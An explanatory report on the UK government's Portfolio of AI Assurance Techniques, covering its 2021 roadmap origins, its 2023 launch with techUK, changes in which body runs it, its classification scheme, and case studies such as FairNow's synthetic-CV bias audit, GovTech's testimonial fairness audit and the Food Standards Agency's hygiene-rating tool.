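# The UK Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques

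## What the portfolio is, why it was made and who has run it

The Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques is a searchable catalogue on GOV.UK, the British government's website. Each entry is a case study in which an organisation describes how it checked an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or how it helps others to check theirs. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body, launched the catalogue on 7 June 2023 with techUK, the UK technology industry's trade association. An accompanying guidance page briefly describes the main techniques and the people who might use them. CDEI and its parent department at the time of the launch, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), no longer exist, and it is unclear which part of government now maintains the portfolio.

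### What AI assurance means

DSIT's guidance page, *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, defines AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system meets relevant criteria. Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays, and wants proof of the vendor's claim that it misses very few. To measure this, someone runs the software on scans where doctors already know the diagnosis, then counts the tumours it misses and the healthy patients it flags. To evaluate the software, someone compares those counts with a criterion, such as the error rate of the hospital's own radiologists. Someone then communicates the result to the people who decide on the purchase, in a form they can understand and have reason to believe.

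Crick (2026) points out in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that, as well as the score, a buyer needs to know the conditions of the test, the uncertainty in its results and how far they apply in the buyer's own setting. For example, the vendor may have used scans from newer machines than the hospital owns, or from younger patients.

Assurance techniques are the particular methods used in this work, such as a bias audit, an impact assessment or a performance test like the one above. DSIT's definition of AI assurance is broad. The criteria may come from regulation, published standards, ethical guidelines or an organisation's own values, and the definition does not require an outsider to do the checking. A vendor that tests its own software against its own values is doing AI assurance. So is an independent auditor the hospital hires, which is third-party assurance.

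Assurance differs from regulation and technical standards, though it depends on both. Regulation sets out what a developer or user of AI has to achieve. A technical standard is a published specification, usually from a body such as the International Organization for Standardization, that gives everyone the same method or threshold. Assurance is the work of finding out whether a particular system meets such requirements. For the hospital, medical device law might require the software to be safe, a standard might specify how to test it, and assurance would be the test of this product and the report on it. James Scott of CDEI similarly explains that standards supply the criteria assurers apply (Scott, in *Introducing CDEI's Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques*). Government documents blur the line a little. The official guidance *Introduction to AI assurance* uses regulatory principles to describe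 "what" AI systems must achieve, and groups assurance and standards together under "how", as tools for trustworthy AI.

### The 2021 roadmap

The portfolio grew out of a government plan to create an AI assurance industry. In its National AI Strategy, published in September 2021, the government committed to producing a roadmap for AI assurance, according to Computing's *UK publishes roadmap to create an 'AI assurance ecosystem'*. CDEI, which was set up in 2018 and was then part of the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), published the roadmap on 8 December.

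CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) starts from an information problem and a communication problem. Organisations need reliable evidence on whether an AI system deserves trust, and the people who rely on the system need that evidence at a level of detail they can use. The hospital has both problems, because it cannot see inside the vendor's software, and even a thorough technical report may mean little to its purchasing team.

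CDEI looked mostly to a market to provide AI assurance. It expected professional services firms to offer assurance alongside start-ups and scale-ups, and the market to flourish within five years (by December 2026), as Innovation News Network's *CDEI publishes roadmap to world-leading AI assurance ecosystem* reported. These firms' services would include audit, certification and impact evaluation. Demand would come from the organisations that build, buy and use AI, which need to satisfy themselves, their customers and their regulators that a system works as it should.

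Government's part was to supply what such a market would lack if left to itself. CDEI named six areas for action:

- raising demand for assurance along the whole AI supply chain
- building a competitive market in assurance services and tools
- developing standards that give assurers and their clients a common language
- creating an accountable profession, so that the assurers are themselves trustworthy
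- setting regulatory requirements in a form that someone can check a system against
- linking industry with independent researchers, who could help to develop techniques and identify risks

CDEI's *Enabling trustworthy innovation by assuring AI systems* (2021) mentions some practical steps: work with DCMS and the Office for Artificial Intelligence, then the government's AI policy unit, on a pilot of an AI Standards Hub; partnerships with professional bodies and regulators to set out "assurable" standards; and an effort to write assurance into the government's coming white paper on AI. Knowledge Hub's *Roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem from CDEI* summarises the plan as treating assurance as a market-based way of managing AI risks that would also complement regulation. The government did not propose to do the checking itself.

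A catalogue of examples fits most naturally under the first two headings. A hospital that has never seen a bias audit is unlikely to ask a vendor for one, and a firm that sells bias audits will struggle to find customers who know they want them. Published case studies could help with both problems by showing buyers what exists and giving suppliers a place to display their services. DSIT presents the portfolio as the latest in a line of measures, after the roadmap and the AI Standards Hub. A catalogue can do less for the other four areas. It does not create standards or license auditors, and firms' descriptions of how they meet a regulator's vague requirement do not make the requirement clearer.

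The portfolio also had an economic motive. When CDEI launched it, CDEI estimated that an AI assurance industry could be worth nearly £4 billion to the UK economy. That figure is extrapolated from the UK's cybersecurity assurance industry, so it depends on the two markets developing alike, but cybersecurity buyers were spending money on a much older and better-understood problem.

### From the white paper to the launch

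DSIT published the white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), on 29 March 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had created the department in February, and CDEI was now part of it. The government set out five principles for AI across all sectors, including safety and fairness, and expected existing regulators to interpret them in their own fields. This kind of approach relies heavily on assurance. A company that sells recruitment software, for example, learns from the fairness principle what to aim for, but almost nothing about how to check whether its software is fair.

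The government therefore committed in the white paper that it "will launch a Portfolio of AI assurance techniques in Spring 2023", as quoted in the law firm Burges Salmon's *AI assurance portfolio of techniques published by CDEI*. The portfolio was meant to help innovators understand how assurance techniques could support AI governance more widely. The government would work with industry to show how businesses already applied such techniques to real uses.

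CDEI launched the portfolio ten weeks later, on 7 June. *From principles to practice* (2023), the CDEI blog post that announced it, gives the immediate reason: CDEI's research had found that firms wanting to assure their systems often did not know which techniques existed or how to apply them. This rationale does not cover firms that know how to audit their products but see no commercial reason to do so.

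techUK had two jobs. It worked with CDEI on the first set of case studies, some of which came from its own members, and it hosted the launch at its offices in central London. CDEI led the project, and its post describes the collaboration as an initial one. The agenda that techUK published beforehand had Susannah Storey, DSIT's director general for digital technologies and telecoms, open the afternoon. A panel followed on how businesses could use assurance, with four speakers:

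- Felicity Burch, executive director of CDEI
- Florian Ostmann, head of AI governance and regulatory innovation at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI
- Luis Aranda, an AI policy analyst at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that keeps its own catalogue of AI tools
- Lisa Allen, director of data and technical services at the Open Data Institute, which works on trustworthy data

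Three firms then shared 45 minutes to present case studies. The speakers were Bea Longworth, public policy manager at the chip maker Nvidia; Filippo Marchetti, head of strategic impact at Trilateral Research; and Anil Bandhakavi, head of data science at Logically. Only Bandhakavi had a technical job title, which suggests that the organisers aimed the event more at managers and officials than at engineers.

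techUK's *Event Round-Up* (2023), from five weeks after the launch, confirms Storey and the panel and mentions case study presentations, without naming the three firms. It also records that people at the event liked being able to filter the portfolio by regulatory principle. Coming from a co-creator of the catalogue writing about its own event, that is thin evidence of usefulness. The account of the discussion is more informative. Speakers raised the need to certify the assurers themselves, as accountancy does with its members, and the burden that certification might bring. They wanted more metrics for AI performance and a better grasp of the existing ones. They also worried that countries and sectors would go separate ways on AI standards. Most of these are problems from the roadmap's list that a catalogue leaves where they were.

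CDEI addressed the portfolio to anybody involved in designing, developing, deploying or procuring AI systems. The guidance page singles out people who make decisions about their organisation's use of AI and people who buy AI for their company, so the portfolio is meant for the hospital's managers as much as the vendor's engineers. DSIT warns that including a case study does not mean the government endorses the technique or the organisation behind it. If the hospital finds its X-ray vendor in the portfolio, it can conclude that the vendor wrote about its methods and that officials published the result, but not that anyone in government tested the software.

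CDEI planned to add to the first set and invited submissions from organisations in all sectors. Scott told users of the AI Standards Hub to expect the next batch in September 2023, and also asked for ideas on how the portfolio could meet its goal of helping organisations navigate assurance.

### Who has run it since

In the first change to the portfolio's management, CDEI was renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA) on 6 February 2024, the day the government published its response to the white paper consultation. DSIT's notice, *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, says the new name more accurately reflects the unit's mission, which it describes as developing tools and techniques for the responsible adoption of AI in the private and public sectors. The new name dropped "ethics" and added "adoption", a word that suits the portfolio at least as well, since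 the catalogue is meant to make companies confident enough to use AI.

RTA lasted less than a year. It closed its blog on 22 January 2025 with a post, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), which explained that DSIT was dividing its staff among other teams. The people who worked on responsible AI in the public sector joined an enlarged Government Digital Service, which builds and runs government's online services. The public attitudes team joined the department's digital inclusion team. Work on the AI assurance ecosystem moved to a new AI Opportunities Unit within DSIT. The post does not mention the portfolio, but the portfolio was part of the assurance work and presumably moved with it.

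In January 2026, a year after the break-up, the guidance page still credited the portfolio to RTA and described RTA as a directorate within DSIT, although the old CDEI address for new case studies had been replaced with a DSIT one.

Meanwhile, DSIT had turned to the market for outside checkers. In September 2025 it published a second plan, the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). In 2026 the government and BCS, the professional body for computing, launched a consortium on AI assurance, as reported in Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026).

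In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and divided its work among other departments. The government's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*, assigns AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office. Science and technology went to an expanded Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). The Government Digital Service went to DCMS, which regained the word "digital" in its name after losing it in 2023. The fact sheet does not mention AI assurance. The head of policy development at BCS wrote that BCS was awaiting official confirmation of where the new consortium would sit (Penketh, in *All change in government departments for the tech sector*).

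Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, called the change a mistake. She argued that DSIT could consider AI as a whole, alongside digital strategy, whereas three departments with wider briefs would now have to work out who does what (Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*). AI assurance is a fair example, since it touches all three.

On 8 September Louise Haigh, Jonathan Reynolds and Lisa Nandy, the ministers in charge of the three receiving departments, partly clarified the division of responsibilities in a letter to the House of Commons committee that covers science and technology. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) describes the split. BIST takes AI growth, investment and infrastructure. The prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office take the AI Security Institute and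 the spread of AI through the Civil Service, and an AI Taskforce leads on overall strategy. DCMS takes cyber security, digital government and oversight of the tech sector. AI assurance is not named among these responsibilities, and the ministers admitted that a "small number of policy areas" were still unassigned. They expected to settle the rest by the end of September, according to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026).

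As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have said publicly who is responsible for AI assurance policy or the portfolio. BIST seems most likely to have taken them over, because DSIT had treated assurance as an industry to grow and had put it in a unit concerned with AI's economic opportunities. However, this is a guess based on how responsibilities were broadly divided, and the Cabinet Office's lead on AI strategy would support guessing that it took them over instead. In late November, GOV.UK still listed DSIT as the publisher of the 2025 roadmap, so the listing does not settle the question.

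In September 2026 the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, asked for evidence by 9 October on which AI testing problems its new Centre for AI Measurement should tackle first. Crick describes the centre as part of the government's AI Assurance Innovation Fund, so at least one assurance programme continued after DSIT closed. It is unclear whether anyone still adds to the portfolio, and the last known address for submitting a case study belongs to DSIT.

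## How the portfolio classifies assurance

Visitors can filter the portfolio's case studies by six search fields. A hospital that wants to check X-ray software, for example, could pick healthcare as the sector, image recognition as the use case and performance testing as the technique. As of May 2026, the fields had 56 values in total.

| Search field | Values | What it describes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
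| AI use case | 9 | The kind of AI | Image recognition and video processing; deep learning |
| Sector | 18 | The industry | Construction; education |
| Principle | 5 | The white paper principles | Fairness |
| Business function | 10 | The part of the organisation concerned | Human resources; risk management |
| Assurance technique | 11 | The method of checking | Bias audit; certification |
| Approach | 3 | The general character of the method | Technical; procedural; educational |

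The sector field follows the standard industrial codes that British statisticians use to classify businesses, so almost any organisation fits an obvious category. The business function field applies across sectors. For example, a bank's recruitment software falls under the financial sector and the human resources function.

The use case field is less tidy because its values overlap. It lists machine learning, deep learning and image recognition separately, although deep learning is a kind of machine learning and most modern image recognition uses deep learning. The X-ray software fits all three. A buyer who selects one will miss any relevant case study labelled only with another.

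DSIT's guidance page lists the three approaches but does not define them. In the ordinary sense of the words, running the software on test scans is technical, a rule about who must approve a purchase is procedural, and a course for radiologists is educational.

### The techniques

CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) divides assurance into two types. Compliance assurance compares a system with an existing standard. Risk assurance addresses an open question, such as what harm a system might do, and relies heavily on the assessor's judgement. CDEI thought independent assessors were essential for compliance assurance but optional for risk assurance. The portfolio drops this division and lists eleven techniques without grouping them. DSIT defines eight of them on the guidance page, and several are easy to confuse with similar techniques.

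An impact assessment anticipates a system's effects on matters such as equality, human rights, data protection or the environment, while an impact evaluation examines those effects once the system is in use. *Introduction to AI assurance* gives the example of a waste company that completes a questionnaire on environmental impact, fairness and transparency before it installs an AI sorting system. Measuring how much more the company was recycling a year later would be an impact evaluation.

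A bias audit examines a system's inputs and outputs for unfair bias. A compliance audit reviews whether a company follows its own policies or external rules. CDEI's *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021) warns that people in AI use "audit" for both, although compliance audits come from the checking of financial accounts and bias audits come from discrimination research. Researchers in that field might submit two equally good CVs, one with a white British-sounding name and one with a South Asian-sounding name. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Working it out* similarly separates a bias audit, which has a narrow target, from a regulatory inspection, which needs several tools and methods.

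In certification, an independent body attests that a product, service, organisation or person has met objective standards. Conformity assessment is a wider term that covers testing, inspection and certification. It gives assurance that a product meets specified or claimed expectations before it enters the market. A certificate for the X-ray software could be the last step of a conformity assessment, but the vendor might stop at testing. Accreditation applies to the organisations that do the checking. For example, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service assesses whether certification bodies are competent. Accreditation is not one of the values in the technique field.

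Performance testing compares a system's results with quantitative requirements or benchmarks, as when the hospital counts missed tumours. Formal verification uses mathematics to establish whether a system satisfies a requirement. Suppose a bank requires that a higher income, with everything else equal, never lowers a mortgage applicant's score. A tester could try thousands of applications and still miss a violation, whereas a proof would cover every possible application. But a proof is possible only if the bank states the requirement exactly. Nobody can write an exact formula for what a tumour looks like, so the hospital has to use performance testing to check its main concern, whether the system detects tumours.

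The search tool also offers data assurance, risk assessment and assurance warranty, which DSIT's list of definitions omits. Further down the guidance page, in connection with the Open Data Institute's work, DSIT describes data assurance as giving people good reason to believe that a dataset suits its purpose and that those who collect, use or share it do so responsibly. *Introduction to AI assurance* defines risk assessment as a search for the potential risks of developing or using an AI product, including harm to the organisation's own reputation. It does not list assurance warranties among its key techniques.

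A single case study can carry several technique labels. Carruthers (2024), in *A Look at Advai’s Assurance Techniques as Listed on CDEI*, reports that all eight entries from Advai, a firm that stress-tests AI systems, have more than one. He thinks this is right because even the best bias audit leaves a system unassured if nobody has assessed its other risks. Enzai, which sells AI governance software, says its four featured products together cover eight of the eleven techniques, including bias audit. Multiple labels reflect how organisations combine techniques, but they make the filter less selective, so a buyer looking for a bias auditor may also have to sift through general governance software.

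### When each technique applies

DSIT's guidance page includes a table that matches techniques to seven stages of an AI system's life, from scoping to retirement. The table has a column for each of the eight defined techniques and a ninth for other ongoing testing.

DSIT marks only impact assessment, compliance audit, certification and other testing in the row for data gathering and preparation. At that stage the X-ray vendor has scans but no model, so it can't test performance. DSIT marks all nine columns in the row for live operation and monitoring, when the hospital can count errors on its own patients, check whether staff follow the rules for using the software, and evaluate how waiting times have changed.

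The table is a reasonable rough guide, although it doesn't quite match the definitions above it. DSIT leaves bias audits out of the data stage, but its definition of a bias audit includes unfair bias in the input data. It would help a vendor to find out that it has too few scans from women before it trains a model on the data. DSIT also marks conformity assessment for live operation, even though it defines conformity assessment as taking place before a product enters the market. Both can hold if a certification body keeps checking a product after first certifying it, as in an example in *Introduction to AI assurance*.

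The search tool has no technique option matching "other ongoing testing". In 2021 CDEI used a similar term for methods including red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. A buyer interested in red teaming therefore has no technique to select for it.

### The five principles

The principle field consists of the white paper's five principles. *Introduction to AI assurance* explains them as follows:

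- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work in a robust, secure and safe way, and organisations should continually identify, assess and manage the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: AI systems should be appropriately transparent and explainable, which leaves open how much is appropriate.
- Fairness: AI systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly against individuals or create unfair market outcomes.
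- Accountability and governance: there should be effective oversight of the supply of AI systems, with clear lines of accountability.
- Contestability and redress: where appropriate, people should be able to contest an AI decision that is harmful or creates a material risk of harm.

A case study from Aival, for example, maps its software to four of these principles. Aival sells software that lets a hospital compare commercial radiology products on its own images before buying one. Under safety, Aival says the software can add noise, contrast changes and other image faults to test how well a product still works. Under transparency, the software produces a heatmap of the parts of an image that a product needed for its result. Under fairness, it breaks the results down by patient group and by scanner. Under accountability, Aival says the hospital will have a record of an objective purchasing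 process.

Aival sensibly makes no claim about contestability, because a test before purchase gives a patient no way to challenge a diagnosis. Its links to the other four principles vary in strength. A breakdown of results by patient group comes close to measuring fairness. The link to accountability is weaker, because a purchasing record helps the hospital justify its choice but does not settle who is responsible when the software misses a tumour.

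DSIT says the mapping covers the "most relevant" principles for each case study. The fairness label therefore means only that a technique is relevant to fairness, not that any AI system has passed a fairness test. Aival's entry gives no results for any radiology product. The mapping also could not establish compliance, because the government left regulators to work out what the principles require in each sector.

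The reasoning behind the mappings also varies between contributors. BABL AI and Holistic AI both have entries about audits under New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of certain software used in hiring and promotion, and requires employers to publish a summary of the results. BABL AI counts publication towards contestability, because applicants can use the results to seek redress. Holistic AI counts it towards transparency and accountability, and does not mention contestability. A note at the top of Holistic AI's entry states that the example does not directly relate to the UK principles, but the entry is still mapped to three of them.

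### Bias audit or compliance audit?

The New York law also makes it harder to distinguish bias audits from compliance audits. FairNow, a company that assesses AI for bias, contributed a case study on auditing hiring software with synthetic data. The OECD's *FairNow*, a copy of the case study in the OECD's catalogue, explains the method. The company generates CVs from templates and adds details that connect each one to a race and gender. The CVs are identical in everything relevant to the candidate's ability to do the job, so FairNow attributes differences in score to the demographic details. This is essentially the experiment with paired CVs that CDEI used to explain bias audits, so the work is clearly a bias audit. It is less clear whether the legal requirement also makes it a compliance audit.

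The city's rules help to answer this. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) tells auditors to calculate an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two. Where the software selects candidates, the formula is:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

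In one of the department's examples, the software selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%). White applicants have the highest selection rate, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. If the software scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

The rules set no minimum ratio. In another of the department's examples, 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women score above the median for "culture fit", a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and meet the audit requirement, though it might still face trouble under discrimination law. An employer with equal ratios could still break the rules by relying on an audit more than a year old, failing to post the results or giving candidates less than ten business days' notice.

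A compliance audit would check those duties, but FairNow's synthetic CVs cannot be used to check them. The rules also allow test data only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, so an employer with three years of ample records has to use data from real candidates. FairNow's technique is best described as a bias audit that some employers can use to meet one part of the law.

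FairNow acknowledges that synthetic CVs may lack the variety of real applications. This limitation matters for both the audit's findings and its legal status. *Introduction to AI assurance* gives the hypothetical example of recruitment software that favours people from a certain area. Addresses may correlate with ethnicity, but the test cannot detect that bias if every CV in a matched set has the same address.

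Both labels fit BABL AI better, and it describes its audits as "simultaneously" compliance audits, certifications and bias audits. Its clients do their own bias testing. BABL AI's auditors then inspect documents, interview employees and examine samples of the test data before deciding whether the client passes. A visitor who filters for bias audits could therefore find one firm that tests software and another that checks its clients' testing. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) discusses a later audit of a different kind, in which the state comptroller examined how the city enforces the law.

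### Sandboxes and warranties

NayaOne sells a sandbox, a closed environment in which banks, regulators and government departments can try out AI without connecting it to their own networks. The sandbox comes with tools for detecting bias, explaining a model's decisions and finding false statements in generated text, and customers can add their own tests. These tests are the assurance techniques, and the sandbox is where customers run them. Isolation protects the customer's systems during a trial but does not test whether the AI is accurate or fair.

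The distinction matters to a buyer because two banks could use the same sandbox and end up with very different assurance, if one ran a thorough set of tests and the other ran a demonstration. The OECD's copy of the entry, *NayaOne's AI Sandbox*, is tagged "sandbox", which is more informative than any of the portfolio's eleven technique values. The sandbox is also hard to describe in the principle field. Under accountability and governance, NayaOne writes only that financial organisations are adopting the sandbox as a way of implementing AI, which is evidence of sales rather than of accountability or governance.

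An assurance warranty promises compensation if a product fails to perform as agreed. Armilla, a company that assesses and insures AI products, offers one that covers targets for, say, accuracy or fairness. Armilla's *AI Insurance* lists Swiss Re among the companies that back the warranty. The warranty does not measure or change how a product performs, so if the X-ray software misses one tumour in ten, it will still do so under a warranty.

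However, a warranty usually requires some measurement. Armilla's *Warranty solutions* describes the company's testing technology as the basis for its guarantees, and someone must measure the product's performance again to decide whether a payment is due. A buyer may also learn something about the product from the terms, because an insurer that backs bad products loses money. Philip Dawson of Armilla argued at an event that insurance encourages assurance when insurers build existing safety tools into their decisions about whom to cover (techUK, 2026). techUK's *Understanding AI insurance and the role it plays in AI assurance* adds that documents about a model's data, limitations and risks would help insurers assess what they are covering.

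In these accounts, insurers are customers for assurance, and a warranty is a commercial product based on it. Dawson also has an obvious interest in the argument. For the hospital, the useful parts of a warranty are the tests and the targets that trigger a payment, because a refund of the licence fee would protect its budget but not a patient whose tumour the software missed.

### General-purpose models and AI agents

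The nine use cases don't include general-purpose models or AI agents. A general-purpose model can write, translate, program and interpret images, so it fits several use cases, but none describes it well. The wording of "virtual agents or artificial conversational interfaces" suggests chatbots and voice assistants rather than AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, such as booking appointments or changing software.

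The portfolio still includes newer systems. The examples on GOV.UK's *Document type* page include FairNow's bias assessment for chatbots and a fairness audit by Resaro, another testing firm, of testimonials written by a language model. But a buyer cannot filter the search to show only entries like these, because the value for natural language processing and generation also covers much older kinds of software, such as programs that sort emails by topic.

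A separate value would be useful because agents need different tests. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for UK public bodies, has separate categories for rule-based systems, machine learning, generative AI and agentic AI. Its tests for generative AI emphasise factual accuracy and harmful content, while those for agents examine how the system behaves on its own in unfamiliar situations, whether it exploits loopholes in its goals and whether a human can stop it. In the portfolio, "performance testing" could mean all of these tests or a single accuracy score. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, by contrast, has included since June 2026 a Salesforce benchmark that evaluates agents on customer management and measures cost and safety as well as accuracy.

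General-purpose models also make it harder to tell what an organisation has assured. *Introduction to AI assurance* distinguishes an AI model, such as GPT-4, from an AI system built on it, such as ChatGPT. None of the six search fields records this difference. If a vendor sold the hospital an assistant that drafts discharge letters using another company's model, tests of that model would reveal little about the vendor's instructions to it, the patient records the assistant draws on or the staff who check the letters.

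The Alan Turing Institute's catalogue sorts techniques by assurance goal and by the models and data they suit. For instance, it lists red teaming as suitable for any model architecture and for "black box" testing, which requires no access to a model's inner workings. The hospital is unlikely to get that access to another company's model, so the "black box" label would be more useful than "deep learning" for working out which tests it could commission.

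## What the case studies contain and who wrote them

Each search result leads to a short article that the contributing organisation wrote under standard headings. The organisation describes the technique and its background, relates it to the white paper's principles and explains why it took this approach. It then lists the benefits and limitations, and usually ends with links to reports, standards or related tools.

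The template has no heading for results. A contributor that has tested a system can put its findings in the description, but it can also complete the template without giving any. An entry about the hospital's X-ray software could cover the choice of scans, the scoring method and the link to safety but omit how many tumours the software missed.

The limitations that contributors report vary in usefulness. In a facial recognition entry that the OECD also publishes, the AI governance firm Credo AI admits that its test images varied too little in quality and did not account for how faces change with age. A buyer could then ask for a test on blurred images or old passport photos. Other contributors mention only that their technique takes time and expertise.

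### Submission and checking

techUK gathered material for the portfolio in 2022 with an online form, techUK's *AI Assurance case studies*. Contributors had up to 200 words each to describe the technique, their reasons for choosing it, its main benefits and its main limitations. Only the description was compulsory. techUK also asked who would receive or act on the output of the technique. The published template has no heading for this, although an audit matters much less if nobody has to respond to it.

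According to the form, CDEI would "sift and quality assure" contributors' answers for relevance to AI assurance, trustworthiness and the government's proposed principles. Neither the government nor techUK has documented any other check, and neither promised to inspect test data, speak to a contributor's client or confirm a figure. DSIT's guidance page lists an email address for later submissions but no criteria for acceptance.

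This fits the notice that inclusion is not an endorsement. The government's stated aim is to show "the range of possible options that currently exist", which does not require the options to be good. Suppliers have an incentive to present inclusion as more than that. When Advai's entries appeared, Carruthers (2023) wrote in *8 Advai use-cases selected for CDEI AI Assurance portal* that "this inclusion underscores our commitment to responsible AI". A buyer who saw only that announcement could easily mistake the portfolio for a quality mark.

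### Growth

The portfolio opened with 14 case studies, according to Burges Salmon. Whittaker, a lawyer at the same firm, later put the number at 72 in *AI assurance techniques*. The article is undated, but Whittaker uses the name RTA, so that count dates from after the renaming in February 2024. It probably also dates from before RTA closed in January 2025, though the name stayed on the guidance page for at least another year. GOV.UK's *Document type* page gives a total of 75.

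The collection therefore grew about fivefold, and nearly all of that growth had happened by the time of Whittaker's article.

A single supplier can do much to shape a collection of this size. Advai's eight entries, published on 12 December 2023, were more than half as many as the whole launch set, and they still make up over a tenth of the total.

### The contributors

The entries, GOV.UK's list of examples, press coverage of the launch and suppliers' announcements together show who wrote 37 of the 75 entries.

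| Type of contributor | Entries |
|---|---|
| Firms that sell AI testing, audits, advice or governance software | 27 |
| Companies that mainly develop or use AI | 5 |
| Research institutes and non-profit organisations | 4 |
| Public bodies | 1 |

Four suppliers wrote 18 of these entries: Advai wrote eight, Enzai four, and FairNow and Holistic AI three each. The five developers and users are Nvidia, Shell, Mind Foundry, Logically and Trilateral Research. Computer Weekly named all five in its coverage of the launch. The Food Standards Agency (FSA) is the only public body, which is too few for a government catalogue, since departments and councils also use AI.

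Suppliers are probably over-represented in this count because they advertise their entries. But even if suppliers wrote none of the other 38, they would still account for more than a third of the portfolio.

The main method is clear from the title or description in 21 of the 37 entries. The sorting below uses that text rather than GOV.UK's labels, which allow several techniques per entry.

| Main method | Entries | Example |
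|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | 6 | FairNow's synthetic CVs |
| Other technical testing | 5 | Aival's comparison of radiology products |
| Governance or compliance software and frameworks | 4 | Holistic AI's risk platform |
| Guidance on process or documentation | 4 | Qualitest's work for NHS England |
| Risk or impact assessment | 2 | The FSA's hygiene tool |

None of the 21 case studies is mainly about formal verification, impact evaluation, data assurance or an assurance warranty. The lack of impact evaluations matters most, because they would show what happened after an organisation started using a system. About half take a technical approach and the rest a procedural one. None is mainly educational, although the launch set included ethics training by Digital Catapult, a technology innovation agency, for start-ups.

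Ten of the 21 case studies are not specific to any industry, and four concern hiring or working conditions in any industry. Three are about health, two about government or national security, and one each about finance and education. None is about agriculture, construction, retail or transport. Some of the remaining entries may cover these sectors, but a construction firm will probably find little by using the sector filter.

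Some entries report a completed check of a particular AI system, some describe a method that others could use, and some describe a product for sale. No search field distinguishes these three kinds of entry.

### A completed check: testimonials in Singapore

Resaro audited a tool that uses a large language model to help teachers write testimonials for students applying to universities or for scholarships. Its client, a Singaporean government agency, wanted to know whether the drafts differed by gender or race. Resaro says in its entry that it generated testimonials for students with similar achievements and compared their tone, formality and choice of adjectives. It gives no sample size and, more surprisingly, does not say whether it found any bias.

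Both are in *Evaluating Fairness of LLM-Generated Testimonials*, the client's own account. The client, GovTech, is Singapore's government technology agency, and it calls the tool Appraiser. Teachers enter a student's gender so that Appraiser uses the right pronouns. They do not enter the student's race, but a language model may infer it from the student's name.

The testers combined different personal qualities, activities and academic achievements into fictional student profiles. They gave each profile one of eight names, which covered every combination of two genders and four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Eurasian). Appraiser then produced 3,520 testimonials, or 440 per name if the testers divided them equally.

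The testers used one existing language model to score the testimonials for positive or negative sentiment, and another to score their formality. They also sorted adjectives into seven categories, such as assertiveness and concern for others, drawn from research on gender stereotypes, and calculated each category's share of the adjectives in each testimonial. For each of the nine measures, they ran a regression, which estimates how much the measure changes with gender or race when the student's qualities and achievements stay the same.

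GovTech reports no significant differences by gender, race or combinations of the two. Testing combinations could have revealed a bias against, say, Indian girls in particular. The student's attributes did affect the text, as they should. For example, describing a student as competitive led to more adjectives about assertiveness.

This is good evidence against large differences on those nine measures, but GovTech's conclusion that Appraiser "does not produce biased testimonials" goes further. The adjective categories come from research on gender, so they may miss racial stereotypes. The test also used only one name for each combination of gender and ethnic group, so it cannot separate the effect of a group from the effect of a particular name. GovTech cites research that found differences in the length of recommendation letters but does not include length among its measures.

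The audit also found that a small proportion of the testimonials contained invented details about the student, and that the model could not interpret some Singaporean awards and programmes. GovTech relies on teachers to correct invented details, and planned to prompt them for more information about local achievements.

Resaro acknowledges in its entry that its access to the underlying system limits this kind of audit, that real teachers may enter different information from the test profiles, and that the client would need to repeat the audit as the model and the students change. Repeating the audit is especially important for a product built on a language model, because a model update could change the results even if the rest of the tool stays the same.

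### A check with the outcome left out: food hygiene

The Food Standards Agency's entry, *Developing an AI-based Proof of Concept that prioritises businesses*, describes a tool to help councils decide which food businesses to inspect first. The pandemic had left councils with a backlog of new businesses awaiting a first inspection. The tool predicted each business's hygiene rating, from 0 to 5, and whether the business would comply with the rules. Officers were meant to combine the prediction with local knowledge, and an inspection would still decide the actual rating.

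The FSA carried out three assessments during development, one each on the risks of the data and technology, the effects on the people and organisations involved, and privacy. Its developers also used FairLearn, a tool for comparing a model's errors across groups. The FSA says it considered economic bias and monitored the model for disproportionate effects. It gives no accuracy or fairness figures in the entry.

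The Food Standards Agency published more technical detail in *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme*, its record in the government's register of algorithms. The model used about 120 pieces of information, including the type of business, its opening hours and census data about the area. According to the record, Cognizant, the company that built the tool, helped to assess its risks and fairness, so the assessment was not third-party assurance.

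The FSA lists two limitations in its portfolio entry: some of the people involved were not ready for an AI tool, and they had different methods of judging its accuracy. The second could make a trial's results hard to interpret. Suppose the model predicts a rating of 3 and the inspector gives a 4. A council that wants exact ratings would count this as an error, but one that only wants to find businesses rated below 3 would count it as a success.

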